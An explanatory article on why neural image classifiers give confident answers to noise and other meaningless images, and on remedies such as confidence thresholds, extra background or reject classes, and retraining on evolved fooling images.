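# Training image classifiers with background, garbage and outlier classes to prevent confident predictions on meaningless inputs

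## Why classifiers give confident answers to meaningless images

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as lion, school bus or teapot. Most are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, each showing something on the list. In use, the network also receives images that show nothing on the list, such as a black frame from a broken camera or a picture of an unlisted animal. It still returns a class, often with a probability near 100%.

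One group of methods for preventing confident answers to meaningless images trains the network on negative examples, which are images that belong to none of the classes. Some of these methods add an extra output for negative examples, called a background, garbage, rubbish or reject class. Others keep the original classes and train the network to spread its probability evenly over them when the input is a negative example. What either change has to correct depends on how the network computes probabilities.

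### Logits and softmax

For K classes, the last layer of the network produces K real numbers, the logits. A larger logit counts in favour of its class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Every exponential is positive, and the division makes the K results add up to one. The largest of them is the network's confidence.

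Suppose the classes are lion, bus and teapot, and an image produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Now suppose another image scores low for every class, with logits of −4, −7 and −8. The exponentials are tiny, but their ratios are the same, so softmax again gives 93.6% for lion. Because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, it discards the information in them that no class fits well.

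The rule that probabilities sum to one does not by itself force high confidence. Three equal logits give each class a probability of one third, the lowest confidence a three-class network can have, but networks rarely produce equal logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed high confidence to the fast growth of the exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output. For example, doubling logits of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%.

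Ordinary training also pushes classifiers towards confident answers. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It never quite reaches zero, so widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest always lowers it a little further. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, had a median confidence above 99.999% on the evaluation images. The median probability left for the other nine classes combined was below one in a million.

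*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, describes softmax as a zero-sum competition between classes that can inflate confidence on images belonging to none of them. The paper instead gives each class its own sigmoid, a function that maps one logit to a probability between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits. All the probabilities can then be near zero at once, but this doesn't guarantee that the logits will be low on strange inputs.

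### Regions without training data

A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and these boundaries divide the whole space of possible inputs, including regions with no training images. For example, a classifier with two classes might take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as input and use them directly as its logits. Its boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, and every other point in the plane falls on one side or the other, however far it is from any training example. The input (2, 1) has a logit gap of 1, which gives a confidence of 73.1%. Multiplying the input by five raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, and multiplying the original input by ten raises the confidence to 99.995%. The confidence rises because the input moves further from the boundary, even though it becomes no more typical of the first class.

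Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's leading hypothesis in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) was that, in a high-dimensional space, the region a classifier assigns to a class may be far larger than the area occupied by that class's training examples. An unrecognizable image deep inside the region can then receive high confidence while resembling none of those examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the explanation to apply to them too, because designers deliberately build them from near-linear parts that are easy to train. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved a theorem to this effect for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They also took images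 of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values before an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

Restricting pixel values to their valid range gives an ordinary network little protection. Most of these scaled-up inputs are not images, because they have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues therefore moved the values back into that range and tested again. The MNIST network still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of the results, and the CIFAR-10 network did so for 99.9%.

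### An early test with Gaussian noise

Goodfellow and colleagues had already run a simpler test in 2014. They drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, each with 784 independent values (mean 0, variance 1), one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 MNIST digit. They fed the samples to several digit classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
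|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | undefined |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, only a linear map followed by softmax, so its result shows that the fault does not require depth. The second row tests the zero-sum account of softmax, and there separate sigmoids removed about a third of the errors. The last row supports the account based on linearity. Units in a radial basis function network respond only near particular points in the input space, so the network has low confidence far from the data. However, these units tolerate little variation in the image and generalize poorly.

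The errors were also concentrated in a few classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as fives and none as eights. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples. It labelled nearly half of these false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. We would expect this pattern if a few classes happened to cover most of the input space far from the training data.

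These percentages are specific to the classifiers and noise used at the time. Roughly two thirds of the values in a standard Gaussian sample fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so these inputs are further from the digits than any real image of static could be. Noise within that range can produce less confident predictions. When Hein and colleagues tested ordinary networks on blurred noise with valid pixel values, mean confidence was 46% for their MNIST network but 83% for their CIFAR-10 network.

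### Outliers and fooling images

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the labelled training images of the real classes. An outlier is an input that belongs to none of those classes, whether it is a photograph, noise or an artificial pattern. The task of telling the two apart goes by several names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that researchers had studied closely related problems under the four names in the title of their survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with little exchange between the four areas. For classifiers with many classes, the usual term is out-of-distribution detection.

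A fooling image is an outlier that people cannot recognize as any class but that a network labels with high confidence. The term comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who used an evolutionary search to produce such images, including static that a network labelled a lion with near certainty. Unlike random noise, a fooling image is usually the result of a search.

Training outliers are the negative examples used to train a network. Unseen outliers are of kinds absent from training, and experimenters use them to test whether what the network learned generalizes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the two sets disjoint because it is hard to know in advance which outliers a deployed system will encounter. A network that can reject only the noise it was trained on is of limited use.

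Some outliers, such as static, stripes and blank frames, are meaningless, while others are merely unfamiliar, such as a photograph of a fur seal shown to a classifier whose classes include "sea lion" but not "fur seal". Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, thought outliers that resemble the real classes might be harder and more dangerous, and gave the example of a diagnostic system that confidently assigns a new disease to a known category. A method can do well on one kind of outlier and badly on the other, so a single figure for both can hide poor performance on one of them.

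### Rejecting inputs by their confidence

High confidence on an outlier does less harm if the classifier is even more confident on real images. Hendrycks and Gimpel based their baseline detector on this observation. It accepts inputs whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold and rejects the rest, so it needs no outliers or retraining. Their MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, but it was still more confident on a randomly chosen digit than on a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

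Confidence serves here as a detection score, a number computed from the network's outputs and compared with a threshold. Papers often use two measures of how well such a score works. An invented example with 20 in-distribution images and 20 outliers shows how to compute both.

| Confidence | In-distribution images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
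| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 16 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random in-distribution image. Here, the 20 outliers and 20 in-distribution images form 400 pairs. Each of the 14 in-distribution images at 0.99 has higher confidence than 19 outliers, and each of the six with lower confidence still has higher confidence than 16. That makes 266 + 96 = 362 correctly ordered pairs out of 400, an AUROC of 90.5%. A useless score would get 50% and a perfect one 100%.

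FPR95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. Papers differ on which images count as positive. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat in-distribution images as positive. Accepting 19 of the 20 in the table requires a threshold just below 0.70, which also accepts four of the 20 outliers, so FPR95 is 20%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Catching 19 of the 20 requires a threshold just above 0.80, which also wrongly flags six in-distribution images as outliers, so FPR95 is 30%. FPR95 values from papers with different conventions are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier and data, whereas AUROC is the same under both.

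*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the baseline averaged an AUROC of 81.6% over five collections of outliers, with classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. ReAct, a newer method that truncates large activations inside the network before computing a score, averaged 87.2%. The baseline did worst on a collection named SSB-hard, at 72.1%, partly because some of the collection's images are not true outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected a sample of SSB-hard by hand and found that 41.6% of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's own classes. Because these images are counted as outliers, a network that correctly recognizes such an object with high confidence gets a lower AUROC.

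The same authors built a cleaner test of 5,879 photographs in 64 unfamiliar classes and added a set of synthetic images. On the unfamiliar photographs, the baseline's average FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, ranged from 47% to 79% across 26 networks. It did far better on the synthetic images. For three networks reported in detail, it accepted no black, white or grey frames and at most 2.2% of smooth noise, but up to 60.5% of one other synthetic pattern. Some newer scores have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. ViM, for example, often did better than confidence on unfamiliar photographs, but with a ConvNeXt network it accepted every black, white and grey frame.

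However, meaningless images are not always easy to detect. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 17.5% on uniform noise, 60.4% on photographs from the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100, and 65.8% on smooth noise, which is made by blurring static. Uniform noise was the easiest outlier to detect in their comparison, and smooth noise was one of the hardest. These figures do not cover fooling images, which a confidence threshold is poorly suited to stop because the search that produces them keeps the candidates that receive the highest confidence.

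## Adding an extra class for everything else

A confidence threshold is applied to a trained classifier that has no output for "none of these". The most direct fix is to add one and train the network to use it. A classifier for lions, buses and teapots then has four outputs, and the fourth is the correct label for a picture of static.

### The loss and the rejection rule

A network for K real classes gets a (K+1)th logit, and softmax runs over all K+1 logits. Images of the real classes keep their labels, and every training outlier gets the label K+1, whatever it shows. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over all N training images:

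$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{real images } (x,\,y)} \log p_y(x) \;+ \sum_{\text{outliers } x} \log p_{K+1}(x)\right)$$

Only the last layer and the training set change, so an existing training program can run the method almost as it stands.

The simplest rule rejects an image when the extra class has the highest probability. Another rule rejects it when p_{K+1} exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the extra class gets 35%, lion 30%, bus 20% and teapot 15%. The first rule rejects the image, but the second rule with a threshold of 50% accepts it as a lion. A threshold of 10% would reject even some images with an 85% probability of being a lion. Such a low threshold may suit a task where mistakes have serious consequences.

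A classifier with K outputs, one for each known class, can still reject an input as belonging to none of them. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as returning the label K+1 whenever an acceptance score falls below a threshold. The classifier's confidence can serve as that score. With an extra class, the network instead learns the score from examples of what to reject.

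### One training step

Take the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 for lion, bus and teapot, and let the extra logit start at 0. The image is static, so its label is the extra class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. Moving each logit against its derivative, with a step size of 1, gives these changes:

| Output | Logit | Probability | Change in logit | New probability |
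|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 4 | 92.0% | −0.92 | 77.7% |
| Bus | 1 | 4.6% | −0.05 | 9.3% |
| Teapot | 0 | 1.7% | −0.02 | 3.5% |
| Extra class | 0 | 1.7% | +0.98 | 9.5% |

The loss on this image falls from 4.08 to 2.35. A second step would bring the extra class to 33% and a third to 59%, at which point the network rejects the image. The loss depends only on the probability of the extra class, so it does not constrain how the remaining probability is divided among lion, bus and teapot.

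Training changes a real network's logits only indirectly, by adjusting weights that all images share, so a step taken for one picture of static also changes the logits for other pictures. This can teach the network to reject static it has never seen, but it can also make the network start to reject real lions. Training on photographs of lions counteracts this, because every step on a real image pushes the extra logit down.

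Without outliers in the training data, training only pushes the extra logit down. As a control, Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, trained networks with an eleventh output besides the ten for the MNIST digits, but with no examples for it. These networks never predicted the eleventh class, even on noise.

### From a constant logit to a background class

Researchers working on handwriting wanted a "none of the above" answer long before the current interest in deep networks. An early version, by Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, needed no negative examples. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe it as a constant α added to softmax as if it were one more logit:

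$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{\alpha} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The constant restores some of the information that ordinary softmax discards. In the earlier example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of −4, −7 and −8 both gave 93.6% for lion. With α = 0, the first set still gives 92.0%, but the second gives 1.8%, and "none of the above" receives 98.1%. The constant also changes training. If the second image really is a lion, its loss rises from 0.07 to 4.02, so the network has to raise the lion logit above α as well as above the other two.

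However, a constant can reject only images whose logits are all low. Static that produces logits of 4, 1 and 0 is still classified as a lion, and training never lowers those logits because the training set contains no static.

Training on negative examples pushes the network to reject meaningless inputs. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) added non-digits to the training of a digit reader to make it better at rejection. John Denker had co-written Matan and colleagues' paper three years earlier. Dhamija and colleagues interpret a trained extra class as Matan and colleagues' formula with an α that the network computes separately for each image. A strange image can then have a high lion logit and still be assigned to the extra class, provided that its α is higher.

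In his doctoral thesis on rejecting "spurious patterns", *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Vasconcelos (1995) compared what he called negative training with several competing designs, including radial basis function networks. He measured how many handwritten letters a digit classifier rejected and how many digits it still recognized. He also used gradient descent to search for inputs that a network would accept as digits, and checked whether they looked like digits. He did this for ordinary networks and for networks with negative training. His method resembles later searches for fooling images.

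Commercial text readers adopted a similar arrangement. The Imaging Source's *Selecting Suitable Classifiers in MVTec HALCON* (2019) describes a machine-vision package whose character classifiers include a rejection class for noise and background clutter. If the user chooses a classifier for the letters A–Z and the digits 0–9, it also assigns colons, points and slashes to the rejection class, even though they are legible, because they are outside that set.

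The extra class is most common in object detectors, which have to find objects in a photograph as well as name them. In many detectors, one network proposes regions of the photograph that might contain an object, and a second network assigns each region to a class. Many of the proposed regions contain no object of interest, so the second network has a background class for them.

A detector therefore gets its training outliers from the same photographs as its real examples. It also routinely rejects inputs, whereas a digit reader may need to do so only after an earlier error, such as a bad cut between two characters. An image classifier has no equally natural source of outliers, so its designer has to choose them. Choices have included photographs from other datasets, noise, and the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues used in retraining.

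### How the share of outliers moves the threshold

Designers also have to decide how many outliers to include. Cross-entropy rewards a network for matching the proportions of its training data, so a network that sees more outliers will reject more readily. For an ideally trained network, Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

$$\frac{p_{K+1}(x)}{1 - p_{K+1}(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{q(x)}{r(x)}$$

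Here π is the share of outliers in the training set, q(x) is how common images like x are among the outliers, and r(x) is how common they are among the real images. For example, images like a blurred photograph of a lion might be nine times as common among the real images as among the outliers.

| Share of outliers in training | Probability of the extra class for the blurred lion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
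| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

The picture and the evidence that it shows a lion are the same in each row. Training a network on 99% outliers still causes it to reject the picture.

A large set of outliers makes this imbalance hard to avoid. In an extreme case, *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (Sharma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) divided an unbalanced version of ImageNet among three networks according to how many images each class had. The network for the rarest classes had 136 classes with 1,643 images in total. The other 114,203 images, about 70 times as many, belonged in its reject class.

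To fix this, they trained on only a fraction of the reject images, then corrected the extra class's logit by adding the logarithm of the undersampling ratio. Suppose a network trained on one in every 50 reject images gives an input a logit of 4 for one real class and 1 for the extra class, and the other logits are negligible. Before the correction, the real class has a probability of 95%. Adding log 50, or 3.9, raises the extra class's logit to 4.9 and makes it the most likely class, with a probability of 71%.

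The correction restores the proportions of the original training set, which may differ from those in use. For example, a designer might collect a million outliers for a system that will receive one a week. According to the formula, changing π for an ideal network multiplies the odds of the extra class by the same factor for every image, so the ranking of images by p_{K+1} doesn't change. If p_{K+1} is the detection score, AUROC stays the same, and a different threshold can undo the change completely. The choice of π matters most under the rule that rejects an image when the extra class has the highest probability, since that rule has no threshold to adjust.

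Real networks have limited capacity, so the share of outliers can also affect what they learn. Dhamija and colleagues cite a report on object detectors in which many background samples made the learned features worse at separating similar object classes, a problem that a new threshold cannot fix.

### The assumption that rejection generalizes

So far the outliers in use have been like the outliers in training. For unseen outliers, the method depends on an assumption that Dhamija and colleagues wrote down formally. In the notation used here, it has this form:

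$$p_{K+1}(x) \approx 1 \text{ for all training outliers } x \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p_{K+1}(z) > p_k(z) \text{ for all unseen outliers } z \text{ and all } k \le K$$

The left side is easy to check because the designer has the training outliers. The right side covers an unlimited range of images, from static to objects nobody has yet photographed. It requires less certainty about each image, since the extra class only has to score higher than every real class, but it must hold for all of them.

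The loss doesn't guarantee that a network that rejects its training outliers will reject other meaningless inputs, even in one dimension. Suppose the input is a single number x, with training outliers near 0, buses near 1 and lions near 3. Let the extra logit be 0, the bus logit 10x − 5 and the lion logit 20x − 25. The network then classifies its training data correctly. It rejects x = 0 with a probability of 99.3%, calls x = 1 a bus with the same probability, and calls x = 3 a lion with a probability above 99.9%. But at x = 100, far from any training data, the lion logit is 1,975 and the bus logit is 995, so the network is almost certain that it sees a lion. The outliers near 0 set a lower boundary for buses, but there were no training outliers above the lions to set an upper boundary for them.

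Standard tests of object detectors can hide this weakness. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the assumption holds for most academic collections, including PASCAL and MS-COCO, because of how they are built. Photographs of a street contain lamp posts and litter bins as well as the cars and people on the detector's list, and the detector learns to call all the unlisted things background. If the test photographs come from the same collection, they contain more lamp posts and bins. The detector can then pass the test by rejecting familiar kinds of object, so its score is little guide to how it would treat a sofa lying in the road.

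In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues knew of no formal test of the background class on unseen outliers, so they ran one with handwritten characters. The extra class caught most of the unfamiliar characters, but the classifier still gave some of them a high probability of being digits.

The assumption also holds only if the training outliers show none of the known classes. Roady and colleagues observe that some datasets include a "clutter" class, but that finding background images without any known class has become extremely difficult for classifiers with 1,000 or more classes. Labelling mistakes do more damage here than in a test set, where they distort a score. If teapots are a known class and some appear among the training outliers, the network learns to reject teapots.

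### Noise, mixed digits and shuffled tiles

Roos's experiments with what he called a null class show that the results depend heavily on the kind of outlier. He began with images of three pixels in a row, so the space of possible images could be drawn as a cube. In each image, two neighbouring pixels formed either an upward or a downward ramp in brightness. A small network trained only on ramps divided the entire cube between the two classes. Roos then replaced half of the training images with uniform noise labelled as null. The regions for the two ramps shrank to fit closely around the real examples, and the null class covered the rest of the cube.

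Uniform noise works well in three dimensions because a few thousand random points fill a cube fairly densely. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and with 256 brightness levels per pixel there are more than 10^1,888 possible images. Roos's training runs each used about 600,000 null images, which is too few to contain every combination of light and dark for even 20 pixels.

He therefore tried three kinds of null image:

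- **Uniform noise**, with an independent random value for every pixel.
- **Mixed digits**, each the average of two images of different digits.
- **Shuffled digits**, made by cutting a digit into square tiles, from 1 to 14 pixels wide, and rearranging them.

Roos trained networks on every combination of the three, plus a control without null images, and repeated each of the eight set-ups 30 times. Null images made up half of the training data in every set-up except the control. All the set-ups classified about 99% of ordinary test digits correctly, though the null-trained networks did slightly worse than the control.

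The main test used adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network change its answer. For each pixel, Roos worked out whether brightening or darkening it would increase the control network's loss, then shifted it in that direction, keeping its value between 0 and 1. The size of the shift, which was the same for every pixel, is the strength of the attack. People can usually still read the digit at low strengths. At high strengths the image often doesn't look like any digit, though an ordinary network may still classify it as one with high confidence.

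| Null images in training | Strengths at which the network rarely named a wrong digit |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise only | Little better than the control |
| Mixed digits, with or without noise | Up to about 0.6 |
| Shuffled digits, with or without noise | From about 0.5 upwards |
| Mixed and shuffled digits | The whole range from 0 to 1 |

Roos explained the pattern geometrically. Most pixels in an MNIST image are almost black or almost white, so the digits lie near the corners of a 784-dimensional cube. The attack moves an image away from its own corner and towards another. Averages of two digits lie between corners, where weak attacks end up. Shuffled digits keep their black and white pixels, so they lie near other corners, where strong attacks end up. Uniform noise rarely lies close to the images that either weak or strong attacks produce.

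None of the networks had trained on adversarial examples, so those trained with mixed and shuffled digits as outliers had learned to reject a new kind of image. This worked because the outliers lay in the regions that the attack would reach, which a designer has to know or guess beforehand.

The protection also led the best networks to reject nearly every image with an attack strength above 0.1, including many that people could easily read. The share of outliers in training may be partly responsible, since null images were about ten times as common as any single digit, which tips doubtful cases towards rejection. A system that reads bank cheques could pass rejected images to a clerk, but a system without human review would be much less useful on slightly noisy images.

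Roos also made every attack image using the control network and then tested the other networks on it. An attacker with access to a null-trained network could search for images that it labels as digits, but the experiment didn't test this. Roos left realistic photographs and stronger attacks, which take many small steps, to later work.

### Several reject classes instead of one

A single extra class has to cover inputs as different as static and slashes. Sharma and colleagues found that the images in their reject class varied so much that the class was hard to fit. Dhamija and colleagues objected that a single class forces all outliers into one region of the network's internal features, even outliers that closely resemble different real classes. If the outliers have their own labels, the network can have several reject classes.

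Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did this for photographs of skin conditions. Their dataset had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as the real classes and the other 199 conditions as outliers. Rare conditions together made up about a fifth of the larger collection from which the cases came, so a classifier limited to the common conditions would often have no correct class for a patient.

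Roy and colleagues gave every outlier condition in the training set its own abstention class. Their loss has a fine term, which is cross-entropy over all the individual conditions, and a coarse term, which is cross-entropy over just two categories, inlier (one of the 26 common conditions) and outlier. Suppose a patient has a rare condition from the training set, and the network gives 25% to that condition, 35% to other rare ones, 30% to eczema and 10% to the remaining common ones. The fine loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39. The coarse loss uses the total probability of the abstention classes, so it is −log 0.60, or 0.51. The coarse term therefore penalizes mistaking a rare disease for a common one more than confusing two rare diseases.

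Adding up the abstention classes can also change the decision. If no single rare condition in this example gets more than 25%, eczema is the most probable single condition, and a rule that picks the most probable class would return it. The abstention classes total 60%, so a rule that uses their sum would refer the patient to a doctor. An unseen condition is particularly likely to split the probability this way, because it may resemble several rare conditions without matching any of them.

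The experiment tested the assumption about unseen outliers more directly than the usual detector benchmarks do. Roy and colleagues split the 199 rare conditions into training, validation and test groups of similar size, with no condition or patient in more than one group. All the photographs came from the same source, so the network could not identify outliers by a different camera or background. With their loss, the network detected unseen diseases better than with leading methods that also trained on outliers. Roy and colleagues also found gains on general image benchmarks.

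The method needs outliers that somebody has sorted into classes. Dermatologists had already diagnosed these cases, but static and abstract patterns have no comparable categories. Some of the rare conditions had only one case, which is hardly enough to learn a class from, although the coarse term still lets that case help the network distinguish rare conditions from common ones. Roy and colleagues thought that their strict separation might underestimate how well the classifier would do in a clinic, where some patients would have rare conditions that the network had seen in training.

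## Retraining a network on the images that fooled it

A designer can search for images that a network gets wrong and train on those, instead of collecting outliers. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that a trained network labelled with high confidence, trained a new network to put such images in an extra class, and then ran the search again on the new network. This is a demanding test because the second search is aimed at whatever the new network still gets wrong.

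They tried this on two networks. LeNet classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST and misclassified 0.94% of them. AlexNet sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of them.

### The evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the changes that improve their scores. Here each candidate was an image, and its score for a class was the probability the network assigned to that class. The algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

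Nguyen and colleagues used the MAP-Elites algorithm, which stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks a stored image at random, changes it slightly and shows the result to the network. Suppose the stored images for lion, bus and teapot have scores of 35%, 80% and 20%. If a changed copy of the bus image gets 60% for lion, 10% for bus and 30% for teapot, it replaces the stored images for lion and teapot, while the old bus image stays.

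An image that began as an attempt at a bus can therefore become an ancestor of the best lion image. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) call this goal switching and cite evidence that searching for all the targets together gives a better result for each one than searching for them separately. Goal switching isn't needed to produce the fooling images, since Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they searched for one class at a time.

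### Two ways to encode an image

The simplest encoding is a list of pixel values. The search starts from random noise and changes each value with a probability that begins at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like static. LeNet's median confidence in them reached 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the search found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

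The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel, x and y, and computes its colour. For example, a brightness of sin(10y) gives horizontal stripes. Changing the formula to

$$\sin\left(10y + e^{-x^2}\right)$$

bends the stripes near the middle of the picture, in the same way on the left and the right. The search changes the functions, weights and connections of the CPPN instead of individual pixels, so one small change can alter the whole picture. CPPNs start without hidden units and gain them over time, so the search tries simple patterns before complicated ones.

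CPPNs can also draw recognizable things. People have bred pictures that both humans and AlexNet recognize on the website PicBreeder, where visitors choose the pictures they like and the site produces altered copies for the next round of choices. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would produce recognizable pictures too, but it mostly produced abstract patterns with a few features of the target class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

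AlexNet's median confidence was 88.11% for the CPPN images after 5,000 generations and 86.7% for photographs that it classified correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the CPPN images would therefore reject more than half of the correctly classified photographs.

### The retraining loop

Nguyen and colleagues used CPPN images for retraining, in these steps:

1. Train network 1 on the n ordinary classes.
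2. Evolve CPPN images that network 1 assigns to those classes with high confidence.
3. Add a sample of the images to the training set as class n+1.
4. Train network 2 on the enlarged set, with the usual loss for an extra class.
5. Evolve new images against network 2, add some of them to class n+1, and train network 3.

The designer can repeat the loop any number of times without adding a class n+2, because an image that fools any of the networks goes into class n+1 with the other fooling images.

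Half of the images in each sample came from the first generation of a search and half from the last. The extra class therefore contained many plain CPPN patterns as well as highly evolved ones, so the network could learn what CPPN images look like in general, whether or not they had fooled the previous network.

### Fifteen networks for MNIST

For MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images in the first round, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and 1,000 in every later round. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives the results for all 15 networks. The last column is each network's median confidence in new images evolved against it.

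| Network | Fooling images in training | Error on digits | Median confidence after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 0.87% | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.96% | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.99% | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01% | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 0.86% | 99.51% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 0.94% | 99.48% |
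| 11 | 15,000 | 0.93% | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 0.98% | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 0.90% | 99.93% |
| 14 | 18,000 | 0.96% | 99.15% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

Retraining did not make the networks worse at recognizing digits, but the search still found images that fooled them, even when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, as they did for network 15. Networks 4 and 7 look like partial successes, but the improvement did not last. Network 5 trained on everything network 4 had seen plus 1,000 more fooling images, and its median confidence on new fooling images was back at 97.55%. Each round trained only one network, so the dips at networks 4 and 7 may be due to chance variation in training.

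The supplement also gives each network's error on a larger test set that includes fooling images held back from training. Network 15 made 95 errors on the 10,000 digits and about 97 on the larger set of 12,300 images, so it got only about two of the 2,300 held-out fooling images wrong. A new search against the same network still produced fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%, a weakness that a test on the held-out images alone would have missed.

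### One round on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the roughly 1,300 photographs in an ordinary class. They then trained a new AlexNet and repeated the search for fooling images. Median confidence in the images the search produced fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

The new network classified photographs as well as the old one, with an error of 42.6% on the original test images. Its error fell to 41.0% when the test set also included 2,000 held-out fooling images, so it must have recognized nearly all of them.

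Retraining therefore helped considerably on ImageNet, although many summaries leave this out. In an interview for NVIDIA's *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, Clune, Nguyen and Yosinski themselves said that none of their attempts to make networks immune had worked. No network did become immune, but their statement omits the large difference between the results on the two datasets. Their paper limits the negative conclusion to MNIST, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) reports both results.

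Nguyen and colleagues state that retraining did not prevent fooling unless the extra class was over-represented sevenfold, but they do not give the figures. A shift in the threshold probably explains only part of this effect. By Bayes' rule, an ideal network that gave an image a 99% probability of being a lion and a 1% probability of belonging to the extra class would still give lion 93% after a sevenfold increase in outliers. The additional images probably also changed which features the network learned. On MNIST, however, over-representing the extra class did not help.

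To find out what the new AlexNet had learned, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognizable pictures from PicBreeder. It assigned 45 of them (64%) to the extra class, although it had not been trained on CPPN images like them. It had evidently learned something about the style of CPPN images in general, which helps explain why the new search had trouble. The drawback is that the network rejected most of these pictures because of how they were made, even though people could recognize them. This hardly matters for a system that only receives photographs, but it would matter for one that also has to recognize drawings or logos.

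### Why the two datasets gave different results

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits. This is plausible because photographs have textures and shading that a short formula like a CPPN rarely produces. A digit is little more than a few smooth strokes on a plain background, which a CPPN can draw easily.

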